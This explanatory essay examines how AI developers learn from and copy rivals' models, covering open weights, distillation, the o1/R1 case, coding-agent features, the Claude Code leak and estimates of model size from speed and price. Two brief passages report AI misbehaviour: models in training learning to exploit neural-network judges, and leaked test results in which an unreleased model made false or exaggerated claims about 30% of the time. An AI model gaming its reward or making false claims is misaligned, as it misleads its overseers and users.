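# Open model weights and competition when rivals can copy from outputs, performance and price

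## What rivals can see of a closed model, and what a release adds

Some developers of large AI models publish the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, so anyone can download the model, run it and change it. Others keep the weights on their own machines and sell access. OpenAI published its first language model, GPT-1, with both code and weights. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that industry observers noticed developers becoming secretive at about the time models became worth money. Both practices continue. Of the 96 models RedMonk, a firm of software analysts, used for its overview *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026), 51% were open in some way.

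To earn money from a model, a company has to let the public use it, and the public includes competitors. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 but kept the weights private. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, gave it 66 points on its index of general ability, the highest score it had measured and five points above the best model from any other company. Anybody could then pay to use it, including OpenAI and Google, which have billions of dollars to spend on competing with it. Such rivals still lack the weights, but these are only one part of what Anthropic has.

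### The parts of a model

A model that predicted the price of a house from its floor area alone could have a single weight, the price per square metre. Training would adjust that number until the predictions fitted past sales. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, or parameters.

A model's architecture specifies the calculation that uses its weights. Moonshot AI's fact sheet, *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers and 896 "experts", which are blocks of weights. The model uses only 16 experts for each token, the unit of text that models read and write and that providers charge for. A token is about three quarters of an English word. As a result, K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for a given token. The number of these "active parameters" largely determines the cost of computing an answer.

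Few developers fully describe their training data and method. One exception is *K2-Horizon* (2026), in which the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence documents six models stage by stage. The team first trained the largest model to predict the next token across 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers, a stage known as pre-training. They then trained it on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including longer documents and records of agents (models that act on their own, for instance by running searches or editing files).

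Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or agent, came last and took 13.3 days. The team trained five copies of the model with reinforcement learning, each in a different field. In this method, the model tries a task, a program scores the result, and training favours whatever succeeded. A copy learning to search, for example, is rewarded for returning the right answer. The team then merged the five copies into one, which took a few minutes, and finished with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. The examples here demonstrated tasks in formats that the merged model had handled badly.

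A closed model also includes software that has nothing to do with learning. Serving software spreads the language model over many chips and groups many users' requests together so that each costs less. The product built around it adds filters, web search, tools and hidden instructions placed before the user's message. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) accordingly defines a closed model as a whole system containing one or more language models.

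### What a release discloses

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) applies the term on that basis alone, regardless of training data, training code or licence. Michaelov and colleagues also require the architecture and enough code to run the model and read its token probabilities. After the words "The capital of France is", for example, a model might give "Paris" a probability of 97% and "a" 1%, with the rest split among thousands of other tokens. A customer of a closed model usually gets only the word "Paris", without the probabilities.

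"Open source" is a stronger and disputed claim. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, asks for weights, architecture, the code that runs the model and detailed information about the training data, but not the data itself. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reports that leaving out the data remains contested. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) is stricter. It splits a release into 17 components and sorts them into three classes. The lowest class requires little beyond architecture, final weights and documentation. The middle class adds the code for training and testing, and only the top class requires the datasets and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. A single restrictive licence disqualifies the release. Under that rule, Kimi K3 would not reach even the lowest class, because its licence puts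 conditions on large hosting companies.

Openness has many dimensions, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued, and closed models vary in how much access they give. A closed model is generally one that outsiders can use only through its developer's service or a licensed host. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists four arrangements for closed models. The developer may give outsiders no access, or offer the model only inside an app. It may sell access through an API, an interface that lets outside software send requests and receive answers, as when an airline's website passes on a passenger's question. Or it may also let customers use the API to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples.

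Two open releases from 2026 differed widely in how much they disclosed. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a 1.56-terabyte package, according to the newsletter Interconnected. It also published a 47-page technical report and six repositories of engineering code, which Diogenes checked one by one in the research notes *Kimi K3*. The repositories include the system of isolated test computers in which K3 learned to act as an agent. The K2 Team also released weights and code, but added 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data, the logs of its training runs and the programs that produced the data. The team considers those programs the part of development that open releases most rarely disclose.

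Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, compare weights to a cake, from which nobody can confidently work out the ingredients and the baking. They argue that even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have turned Meta's open-weight Llama 2 into the next best thing, because Meta kept the training data. That seems right about an engineer, but less clearly right about a company that already had data, chips and a training programme, and for which Llama 2 was one more model to study.

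### What a closed model shows anyway

Rivals can learn much about a closed model without any release. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists the model's speed (62.2 tokens a second), its price ($10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written) and the 110 million tokens it wrote during the company's tests. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives that OpenAI model's knowledge cutoff as April 2026, which gives a rival some idea of how recent its training data were. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists a May 2026 cutoff for Anthropic's Opus 5, along with five settings for how hard the model reasons and an output limit of 128,000 tokens.

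Rivals can also buy the model's answers, in whatever quantity they will pay for and the developer will sell. Developers often hold back the reasoning trace, the working that a model writes out before its final answer. For example, a model asked for 17 × 24 may write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add them, but the customer may see only 408 or a summary of the steps. Rivals can learn from published papers too. Moonshot had described two of K3's main architectural ideas in papers, with code, before it launched the model.

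A rival can misread all this because it observes the whole system, not just the model. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1, other Claude models wrote about 4% of the output because Anthropic's service passed them the requests that its safety checks had flagged. An outsider cannot tell whether a good result comes from the weights, a hidden instruction, a tool or a filter, which Michaelov and colleagues call the credit assignment problem. The system may also change over time. They note that the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on one test of recognising prime numbers moved by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Their concern is with scientific inference, however, and a company looking for ideas can act on weaker evidence than a journal would accept.

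Kimi K3 was in effect a closed model for its first days, so it allows a comparison of what outsiders could see before and after the weights were released. Customers could use it from July 16, 2026, and the weights followed towards the end of the month. RedMonk puts the usual delay at 10 to 14 days for Chinese models and often a hundred or more for American ones, if their weights are released at all. Before the weights came out, the newsletter The Batch reported the price, speed, test scores and what Moonshot had announced about the design in *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. It listed the active parameter count and the training data and methods as undisclosed, and estimated that the model had 50 billion active parameters.

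That figure is 2.8 trillion multiplied by 16/896. The true number is 104 billion. The calculation treats every weight as belonging to one of the 896 experts, but some parts of the model, including two shared experts, work on every token. On other points, the release mostly added detail to what people already knew. The Batch had already reported that three of every four attention layers (the layers that relate a token to the text before it) use a cheap method with a fixed-size memory. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives the exact split, taken from the released configuration, as 69 layers of that type and 24 that can look back over the whole text.

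### What a copier needs

A demonstration shows rivals that a capability is possible, which spares them the risk of spending money on something that can't be done. To match it, they also need to know how to achieve it, which involves architecture, data and training method. Michaelov and colleagues make much the same distinction for scientific research. They argue that a closed model is enough to prove that a capability exists but useless for explaining the mechanism behind it. Open weights are only sometimes enough to explain the mechanism, because the explanation may also require the data or the training code. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, replicating a model outright requires access to nearly all of its components and development processes.

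The copier also needs chips, staff, data and the money to pay for them. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argues that few organisations other than the major laboratories and governments have enough of these to work at the leading edge, however much others publish. A copier that obtains the finished model can do without most of these. It could do so if the developer published the weights, or by stealing them, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed, publicly documented case of such theft as of December 2025.

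| Channel | Knowing that it can be done | Knowing how | Having the means | Having the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations and benchmark scores | Yes | Little beyond a direction | No | No |
| Answers bought through an API | Yes, in detail | Hints | Partly: answers can serve as training data | No, though a copy may come to resemble it |
| Speed and price | Yes, and at what cost to the customer | Hints about size and efficiency | No | No |
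| Published reports | Yes, if the reader believes them | As much as the developer chooses to tell | No | No |
| Downloadable weights | Yes | Architecture in full, training only in part | Partly: no training bill, but chips to run it | Yes |
| Released training data and code | Yes | Yes | Data, but no chips or staff | Only after repeating the training |

Answers are listed under "means" because of distillation, which is training one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher). Developers routinely do this with their own models. RedMonk notes, for example, that Google's small Gemma models are distilled from its larger Gemini.

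A copier's remaining gap is usually measured in time. If one developer shows a capability in January and a rival matches it in July, the lead time was six months. Because models have different strengths, these comparisons often use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI produces by combining many benchmarks into one score. The version in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* combined 39 benchmarks.

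### Who the rival is

A frontier developer is a company whose best models are at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A rival that is also a frontier developer, or is close behind with comparable funds, already has the means to build such a model and has a finished model of its own. It may want a competitor's knowledge of how a particular thing works.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so a small firm, by contrast, would gain little from complete instructions for building one. A finished model that the firm can adapt to legal drafting or a neglected language is worth a great deal to it.

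Hosting companies sell computing time, and open weights let them sell access to the model too. On the day Moonshot released K3's weights, the programmer Willison (2026) found seven providers offering it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at the same $3 per million input tokens that Moonshot charged. Analysts cited by Outlook Business expected few users to run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters on their own machines, which leaves the big cloud companies as Moonshot's main route to business customers. Moonshot has reportedly sought a share of their revenue. A customer that does run the model in-house is hardly a competitor, but it keeps its data to itself and stops paying for an outside API.

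Licences treat these parties differently. Moonshot AI's licence for K3 requires a separate agreement from any business that sells access to models and has, with its affiliates, more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months. Interconnected calls that threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform passes it. Purely internal use is exempt. As written, the licence lets a frontier developer analyse K3 in its own laboratory without permission, and requires Moonshot's consent only for commercial use of K3 or a derivative. Nobel and colleagues point out that Meta's Llama 3.2 licence instead excludes any company that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released, a condition that affects Meta's largest competitors but not ordinary hosting firms.

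## Rebuilding a capability or feature after seeing it work

A company deciding whether to copy a rival's new capability already knows that it can be built, which the rival didn't know at the start. Suppose a project costs $200 million and would bring in $1 billion if it succeeded, so the company needs a 20% chance of success to break even. At a 10% chance, the expected return is $100 million, so the company would lose $100 million on average and should turn the project down. If a rival then shows a working version and the chance rises to 80%, the expected return is $800 million and the average gain is $600 million.

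The copier's odds of success are still below 100%, because the first company may have had data or people that the copier lacks. The payoff will probably be smaller too, since the first company has already signed up customers. But at 80% odds, the copier would break even on average with a payoff of $250 million, a quarter of the original prize.

A demonstration can also lower the cost. Suppose the $200 million was meant for four different approaches at $50 million each. If an engineer can tell from using the rival's product that it can't be using two of them, the cost falls to $100 million at most. The team also has a reason to persist with the other two. In the forum discussion *Here’s something that confuses me about o1/o3*, one commenter describes getting a new idea to work in machine learning as weeks or months of "banging your head against the wall" while the results stay worse than the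 old method's. A team in that position has to consider that its idea is wrong, unless a rival has already made the idea work, in which case the team can assume that its own implementation has a bug.

A rival's demonstration matters much less to a company that would have gone ahead anyway. At 60% odds of success, the same project gains $400 million on average, so a company that believed in those odds would have started before the rival showed anything. Seeing the demonstration might make the company hurry or drop an approach, but it would not change the decision to go ahead.

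Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses the phrase "four minute mile" for cases where one developer's breakthrough convinces the others that they can do it too. Roger Bannister ran the first mile under four minutes in May 1954, and several other runners did the same within two years. The comparison has become a popular explanation of why the leading models stay so close in ability. It requires that developers compete too hard to leave a rival's advance unanswered, draw on much the same ideas, and have roughly similar access to money and chips. A university laboratory might meet the first two conditions but lack the money and chips.

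Roger Bannister's sub-four-minute mile may not show that seeing a feat done helps others repeat it. John Landy broke four minutes 46 days after Bannister, but he had already run the mile in about 4:02 and might have broken four minutes that summer anyway. In most of the AI cases, it is similarly unclear whether rivals would have built the capability without first seeing it work.

### Reasoning models after o1

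On September 12, 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 got 74.4% of the problems right with one attempt at each. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model used for comparison, got 9.3%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions, o1 scored 77.3% and GPT-4o scored 50.6%. At first, customers could use only an early version, o1-preview, which scored 44.6% on the AIME.

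OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) outlined the method. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to make better use of its reasoning trace. The model's scores rose steadily with more of this training and with more time spent thinking about each question. The announcement described habits the model had picked up, such as catching its own mistakes and changing approach when stuck, and included traces for several hard problems. OpenAI hid the raw traces from customers, citing "competitive advantage", user experience and the wish to monitor the model's thinking. OpenAI's system card (2024), a safety report published the same day, added only that the training data came from public sources, partnerships and in-house work. OpenAI did not disclose the training tasks, the rule for rewarding answers or the learning algorithm.

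A rival could still learn a lot from this. The size of the jump showed that the approach was worth funding. The description suggested reinforcement learning on reasoning rather than simply pre-training a bigger model. It didn't explain how to score the reasoning, and outsiders guessed wrongly or at least differently. Some thought OpenAI used a second model to grade each step.

Rumours of such a project at OpenAI had circulated for about a year before the launch, and no rival had released anything comparable. By late November several other developers had announced reasoning models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 in January 2025, four months after o1. R1 scored higher than o1 on the same AIME problems, at 79.8%, and lower on GPQA Diamond, at 71.5%. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Its figure for o1 is ten times larger, but it calls that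 figure a speculative guess.

That sequence looks like a demonstration effect. Rivals knew roughly what OpenAI was trying from rumours, but they didn't learn how well it worked until the release. This is only one case, though, and the underlying models were improving throughout, so the same training might have failed a year earlier for anyone who tried it.

DeepSeek then released far more than OpenAI had. It published the model's weights, and *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) described the training recipe. DeepSeek began with its existing base model and trained a first version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program checked each one by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running code against test cases. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the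 right format.

The learning algorithm, called GRPO, compares each answer with the others in its group. If *r* is an answer's reward, its "advantage" is

(*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. A limit restricts how far a single update can move the model, and a penalty discourages it from drifting too far from an earlier copy. GRPO saves memory and computation by dropping the second model of similar size that PPO, the older method, needs to estimate how good each answer is.

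Over 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to reconsider its own steps without being shown how. The team avoided using a neural network to judge the reasoning because the model being trained tends to learn to exploit such judges. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so the team built the final R1 in further stages, including supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples and a second round of reinforcement learning. The paper gives the learning rates, batch sizes and length limits. A rival reading it in 2025 no longer had to infer anything from o1 and could also use R1 itself as a teacher model.

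It is harder to say what DeepSeek owed to o1. DeepSeek researchers had published the GRPO algorithm earlier in 2024, before OpenAI announced o1. Guo and colleagues credit two members of their own team with showing that rewarding correct outcomes is enough to produce long reasoning. They also acknowledge that web pages in the base model's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though they say they did not add such text on purpose. DeepSeek already had the algorithm, the base model and the staff, so OpenAI may mainly have given it a reason to spend heavily on combining them.

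Anthropic may have been faster still. A researcher at Epoch AI heard "through word of mouth" that the company had rebuilt the reasoning method within about two weeks of the announcement, and found this believable. The report is second-hand and should carry little weight on its own, but it fits with what Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said a few months later. *DeepSeek Don't Panic* quotes him as saying that Anthropic, DeepSeek and "many other companies" had found that this kind of training greatly improved performance on tasks such as mathematics and coding competitions. Anthropic had reasoning models by then but had not released one, so anyone judging by its public releases would have thought it was still working out the method.

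### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

The second case, AlphaFold 2, has a clearer record of what the copiers knew. This system from Google's DeepMind predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. It competed in CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest in which groups predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. DeepMind presented its results late that year but did not publish the full paper until July 15, 2021.

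A small academic team published its own system, RoseTTAFold, on the same day. According to Epoch AI, the team knew during the seven months in between that AlphaFold 2 learned the whole path from sequence to structure as one system, and that the input included related sequences from other organisms. The team also knew that the network used attention, as language models do, and a module that handles rotations of the structure consistently. It didn't know the specific architecture, the quantities that training minimised or DeepMind's training techniques.

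The team filled the gaps with a design of its own. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* describes RoseTTAFold, a network with one track for the sequence, one for the distances between parts of the protein and one for coordinates in space. The tracks exchange information as the prediction develops. The TM-score measures how closely a predicted shape matches the true one, and 100% is a perfect match. On the CASP14 proteins, RoseTTAFold averaged 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 averaged 90.2%, according to values Epoch AI read off the paper's chart. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much computing to train as AlphaFold 2.

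The team therefore got most of the way in seven months with a handful of facts about the design. It is impossible to know how long it would have needed to close the remaining ten-point gap without DeepMind's paper, because the paper's publication ended the experiment. The team was also unusually well prepared. Its members were academics with little money by DeepMind's standards, but they had years of experience in the field and a working system. Their laboratory had produced one of the two best entries in the contest's automated category, which did not include AlphaFold 2.

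The o1 and AlphaFold examples are subject to selection bias. People discuss them because somebody matched the original results or came close. A company that fails to reproduce a rival's result has no reason to publish the failure, so the known cases make reproduction look easier than it is.

### Copying a product

Product features should be easier to copy than capabilities, since users can see most of what a feature does. Coding agents are a good test because several companies sell nearly the same product. The user types a request in a terminal, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands until it has finished. The agent consists of a language model and a "harness", the ordinary software around the model that supplies tools, stores a record of earlier steps and prompts the user for approval before risky actions.

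Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 releases of five coding agents for *Hidden in Plain Sight*. The first release in each series shows when that product came out.

| Agent | Developer | First release in the study | Source code public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | February 2025 | No |
| Codex | OpenAI | April 2025 | Yes |
| Gemini CLI | Google | June 2025 | Yes |
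| OpenCode | Anomaly | June 2025 | Yes |
| Qwen Code | Alibaba | July 2025 | Yes |

Anthropic's two largest American competitors released their own versions two and four months after it did. Claude Code was not the first agent of this kind, however. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) calls the open-source program Aider the pioneer of the field. OpenAI may well have begun before February, too, because two months is a short time to see a product, decide to compete with it and release one.

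Individual features give clearer evidence of rebuilding. Claude Code's first recorded version could already hand part of a job to a subagent, a separate session of the model with its own instructions. The other four agents added this feature between June 2025 and March 2026, and their developers evidently wrote their own versions. In six of the ten pairings of the five agents, the instructions never shared an identical passage of 30 characters. By August 2026, at least 95% of the passages in each agent's instructions appeared in none of the others', although all five agents did similar things.

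Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven agents in July 2026 and compared eight of them with versions from April. In April, Claude Code stood out for its "hooks", which let users attach a script to a particular moment in the agent's work, such as a check before every file edit. By July, nine of the eleven agents had hooks, and Codex used Claude Code's event names word for word. Over the same quarter, modes that let the agent plan but not change anything spread from two of the four big developers' agents to all four, and the number of agents that save a restorable copy at each turn rose from one to three. The researchers conclude that a feature now stops being distinctive within weeks.

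That conclusion is about whether a feature exists, which an audit of source code can establish. It doesn't follow that the copies work equally well. Some of the imitation was also meant to make switching easier. Codex can import a user's saved sessions and settings from Claude Code, which is useful only to customers who are thinking of leaving Anthropic. Copying the names of the hooks probably has the same purpose, since a customer's existing scripts then need fewer changes.

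The basic agent is also simple. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research program of about 100 lines, has a reported score of more than 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Codex, with about 1.1 million lines, has a reported score of 69.1%. As Barbaste and colleagues point out, the two figures come from different models and test runs, so they don't show that the smaller program is better. They suggest that most of Codex's code serves other purposes, such as confining the agent to a safe part of the computer, recovering from errors and keeping costs down. A rival that wants to sell to companies has to write that code too, and would learn little about how to do so from a demonstration.

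### What source code adds

A closed coding agent's harness runs on the user's own computer and sends text to the developer's model, so the user can see more than what appears on the screen. Paixão and colleagues recorded the first request from each release. In Claude Code's latest version, that request had 74,078 characters, of which the researchers' own prompt accounted for 21. Definitions of 20 tools took up 57,346, and most of the rest was instructions on when to use each tool, how to address the user and how many comments to put in code.

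Other developers have used text from Claude Code's instructions. In June 2025, 87% of the passages in OpenCode's instructions matched Claude Code's. Alibaba's Qwen Code, which began as a version of Google's open-source agent, later adopted Claude Code's guidance on to-do lists and memory. By April 2026, that guidance made up 31% of the passages in Qwen Code's instructions. Both overlaps later disappeared as the developers revised their products.

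The system prompt may be the least valuable part of a harness to copy. Barbaste and colleagues cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues, who let a program improve a simple harness and then measured what each part of the new version contributed. Long-term memory added 5.6 percentage points to the success rate, tools added 3.3 and the code that intervenes between steps added 2.2. The new system prompt, on its own, lowered the rate by 2.3 points. If that holds for commercial agents, the useful knowledge is mostly in code that the model never receives.

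In March 2026 the source code of Claude Code became public. An update that Anthropic published on March 30 contained a debugging file that led to the complete source, about 512,000 lines in some 1,900 files. Anthropic withdrew the package, but by then users had copied the code more than 40,000 times, according to *Inside Claude Code*. The company called it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said that the leak exposed no customer data or credentials. An early version had exposed its code in a similar accident in February 2025, according to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026). Neither leak included the model's weights.

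Engineers who studied the code learned how the product did things that users had seen only from outside. Claude Code's memory, for instance, has three levels. A short index is always in the model's context and points to longer notes, which the agent opens when it needs them. Records of past sessions stay on disk, where the agent can search them. When a conversation grows too long, the program first trims the output of old tool calls, then writes a structured summary, and finally compresses the whole conversation and adds back the files and plans in current use. A competitor could have guessed that the agent had a scheme like this, because long sessions kept working, but would have needed experiments to find the thresholds and the order of the steps.

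The code also revealed finished or half-finished features that Anthropic had switched off, including an assistant that would keep working in the background while the user was away and a process for tidying its memory. It included internal test results showing that one version of an unreleased model, code-named Capybara, made false or exaggerated claims about 30% of the time, compared with 16.7% for an earlier version. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) identifies the product roadmap as the real news, since outside developers had already reverse-engineered the tool. That seems right, because competitors could already study the existing features in the product but had no lawful way to study the unreleased ones. A list of what a leading company thinks is worth building is also a kind of demonstration, though a weak one, because it doesn't show that customers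 want the result.

A rival's feature that clearly came from the leak is hard to find. All four competitors had subagents by the end of March. Most of the later borrowings that Barbaste and colleagues trace involve features that can be seen without the source code. Customers need the hook names and the plug-in format to use them, session files are stored on the customer's disk, and tool definitions are sent with each request. A competitor that learned something subtler, such as when to compress a conversation, would leave less of a trace and would have good legal reasons not to mention it. So the lack of visible copying is only weak evidence that the code was worth little.

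The leaked code also loses value quickly. Anthropic put out 494 stable releases of Claude Code between February 2025 and late August 2026, almost one a day. A harness and a model develop together. OpenAI's servers send Codex separate instructions for each model, and OpenAI can change them the day a new model comes out. Barbaste and colleagues found that independent agents can match most of these adjustments by writing special code for each model they support, but can't match the timing. A rival with a perfect copy of the March code would have had a good harness for Anthropic's March models, but not necessarily for later ones.

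### The falling cost of rewriting

Within hours of the leak, programmers were rebuilding Claude Code in other languages. One of them used OpenAI's Codex, according to Kilo's *Claude Code Source Leak*, a timeline from a company that sells its own coding agent. GitHub disabled more than 8,100 copies of the original after complaints from Anthropic. IBTimes UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI'* reported that Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, argued that a Python rewrite did not infringe copyright and could not be taken down. Orosz called it a "clean-room" rewrite, a term that normally describes work by people who have never seen the original. It is doubtful that the term fits a program produced from leaked code, and a large company's lawyers would probably not want to test that in court.

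For a well-funded competitor, the speed of rebuilding matters more than the legal argument. If one person with an AI agent can reproduce the main parts of a commercial product very quickly, the work needed to write its code no longer protects it much from competitors. Established developers are also writing code faster. Codex grew from 621,000 lines to about 1.12 million between April and July 2026.

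But the people who rewrote Claude Code had its source code. The code specified exactly what their AI had to build, including every doubtful case, and they could run the old program beside the new one to compare results. An engineer who has only watched the product has to decide what it does in thousands of situations that no demonstration covers. AI agents make each attempt at that cheaper too, but they help much less with knowing whether an attempt is right, which is work that having the source code removes.

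None of this carries over directly to a capability of the model itself. An agent can rewrite a harness in hours, but to rebuild o1, DeepSeek needed a large base model, a supply of problems with checkable answers and a great many chips. Reading OpenAI's training code faster would not have reduced its need for any of these.

### Parallel work, staff and papers

A rival that matches a new capability soon after its release may not have copied it. Epoch AI uses three months as a typical length for a new training run. Reinforcement learning on an existing model can take less, but if Anthropic did reproduce o1's method in two weeks, it must have had nearly everything in place. In that case, Anthropic learned from the announcement which of its own projects to hurry. The lag between releases can also understate how far behind a rival is. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing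 it, in which case DeepSeek was further behind than the four months between the two releases.

Researchers also carry methods between companies when they talk to one another or change jobs. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce most noncompete agreements. Trade-secret law still forbids taking documents, but engineers who leave remember which experiments failed. A product demonstration almost never includes that information, which may be the most expensive part of what the first company learned.

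Followers lose researchers as well as gain them. Epoch AI notes that some have left OpenAI for the smaller French company Mistral, but that others move from poorer laboratories to richer ones, which can pay more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the equivalent of $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. At least five people in the R1 paper's published author list are marked as having left DeepSeek, and they left knowing more about R1 than the paper's readers do.

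Leaders can also learn from followers' papers. The leading American companies still read the academic literature, and they could use DeepSeek's account of R1 as easily as anyone else. A follower therefore gains on the leader only to the extent that it learns more from the leader than the leader learns from it.

Epoch AI doubts that rebuilding what a competitor has shown to work can make up for having a tenth of its computing power. It points out that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, still spend much more computing on experiments than on their final training runs. If they could learn what to do by seeing a rival's model, they could skip most of those experiments. Epoch AI also cites an economic study that found a real but modest benefit from other firms' research. A 10% rise in research spending by firms with similar technology was associated with a 2–3% rise in a firm's own market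 value.

These arguments concern followers with few resources, and they apply much less to Google, OpenAI or Anthropic watching one another. A company with its own chips can run the missing experiments immediately, and it can use the demonstration to decide which to run first.

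## What price and speed reveal

Developers usually keep the number of weights in a closed model secret, but knowing it would help a rival work out how to catch up. Suppose a developer's new model is much better at mathematics than its last one. If the new model is five times larger, a rival can hope to match it by spending more on chips. If it is the same size, the developer has probably found a better training method, and more chips may not be enough. Any customer can time the model's answers and look up its price, and speed and price both depend partly on size.

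### From speed to size

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chips have to move the weights in use from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic, and memory can supply only so many bytes a second. This limits how fast the model can write:

tokens per second for one user ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token.

A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, each reading 3.35 terabytes a second, can read 26.8 terabytes a second. If a user receives 100 tokens a second, the server can read at most 268 gigabytes per token. At one byte per weight, the model has at most 268 billion active parameters.

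That ceiling depends on things the outsider can't see. It is lower in practice because chips rarely reach their full bandwidth. Providers can also raise it by having a small, fast model guess the next few tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass through its weights. If each pass yields three usable tokens, 100 tokens a second takes only about 33 passes. Newer chips raise the ceiling much further. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* puts the bandwidth of an Nvidia GB200 rack, which joins 72 chips, at 576 terabytes a second.

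| Setup, at 100 tokens a second | Most it can read per pass |
|---|---|
| Eight H100 chips | 268 GB |
| The same chips at 70% of their bandwidth | 188 GB |
| The same chips, with three tokens per pass | 804 GB |
| One GB200 rack | 5,760 GB |

Eight H100s hold only 640 gigabytes, so in the third case the speed doesn't rule out any model that would fit on the server. Storing each weight in half a byte, as many developers now do, doubles the number of parameters in every row.

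Providers also group many users' requests into each pass. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, explained in a lecture for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that different users' tokens need different experts, so together they draw on nearly all the weights. He therefore counts the total weights in his calculation, not just the active ones. Kimi K3 has 27 times as many weights in total as it uses for any one token. The chips must also read the KV cache, which holds the model's stored results for the text so far, for every user in the group.

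Pope's account suggests that speed may depend more on the chips than on the model. Providers want to use all the memory they pay for, so they fill it with weights and KV caches and read through it about once per pass. This takes roughly 20 milliseconds on several generations of chips, so each user gets about 50 tokens a second whether the model is large or small. Artificial Analysis measured 62.2 tokens a second for Claude Fable 5.1, which is not far from that. Some coding products sell a "fast mode" at six times the price, which runs 2.5 times as fast mainly because each group has fewer users. A rival that timed only the fast mode would calculate a ceiling on the model's size 2.5 times lower than one that timed the normal mode.

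DeepSeek's R1 can be used to check the formula, because DeepSeek released the weights and, in March 2025, published figures about its servers. Users received 20 to 22 tokens a second. An outsider who assumed eight chips with the H100's bandwidth would have calculated a ceiling of about 1.3 trillion weights at one byte each. R1 has 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active. DeepSeek was spreading the model over 144 chips to write its answers, which raises the correct ceiling to about 23 trillion. Both ceilings were true, but too far above the actual figures to be useful.

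Speed is a better guide to relative size when both models come from the same company, since they probably run on similar chips with similar software. Epoch AI uses such a comparison to suggest that OpenAI's "mini" models have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. This inference still depends on OpenAI batching users' requests the same way for both.

### From price to cost

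Price gives a rival a second way in. Suppose a developer charges $10 per million output tokens and rents its eight chips for $16 an hour, or $2 each. If half the price is profit, a million tokens cost $5 to produce. The server then has to write 3.2 million tokens an hour to cover its rent, or about 890 a second across all users. In general,

tokens per second = hourly cost / (3,600 × price per token × (1 − margin)).

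At a price of $10 per million tokens, a developer with an 80% margin has costs of $2 per million, and its server must produce about 2,200 tokens a second. If the developer is losing money and each million costs it $20, the server produces about 220 a second. The same price is therefore consistent with a tenfold difference in server output, and a rival can't tell from it whether the developer is efficient, content with a thin margin or subsidising its customers.

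Most of the efficiency comes from grouping users, because one reading of the weights then serves everyone in the group. Pope estimates that serving users one at a time could cost a thousand times as much per token. By the same rough calculation, a model that uses an eighth of its weights for each token needs around 2,400 requests in a group before arithmetic rather than memory becomes the limit. A rival with few customers might therefore copy a model exactly and still be unable to match its price.

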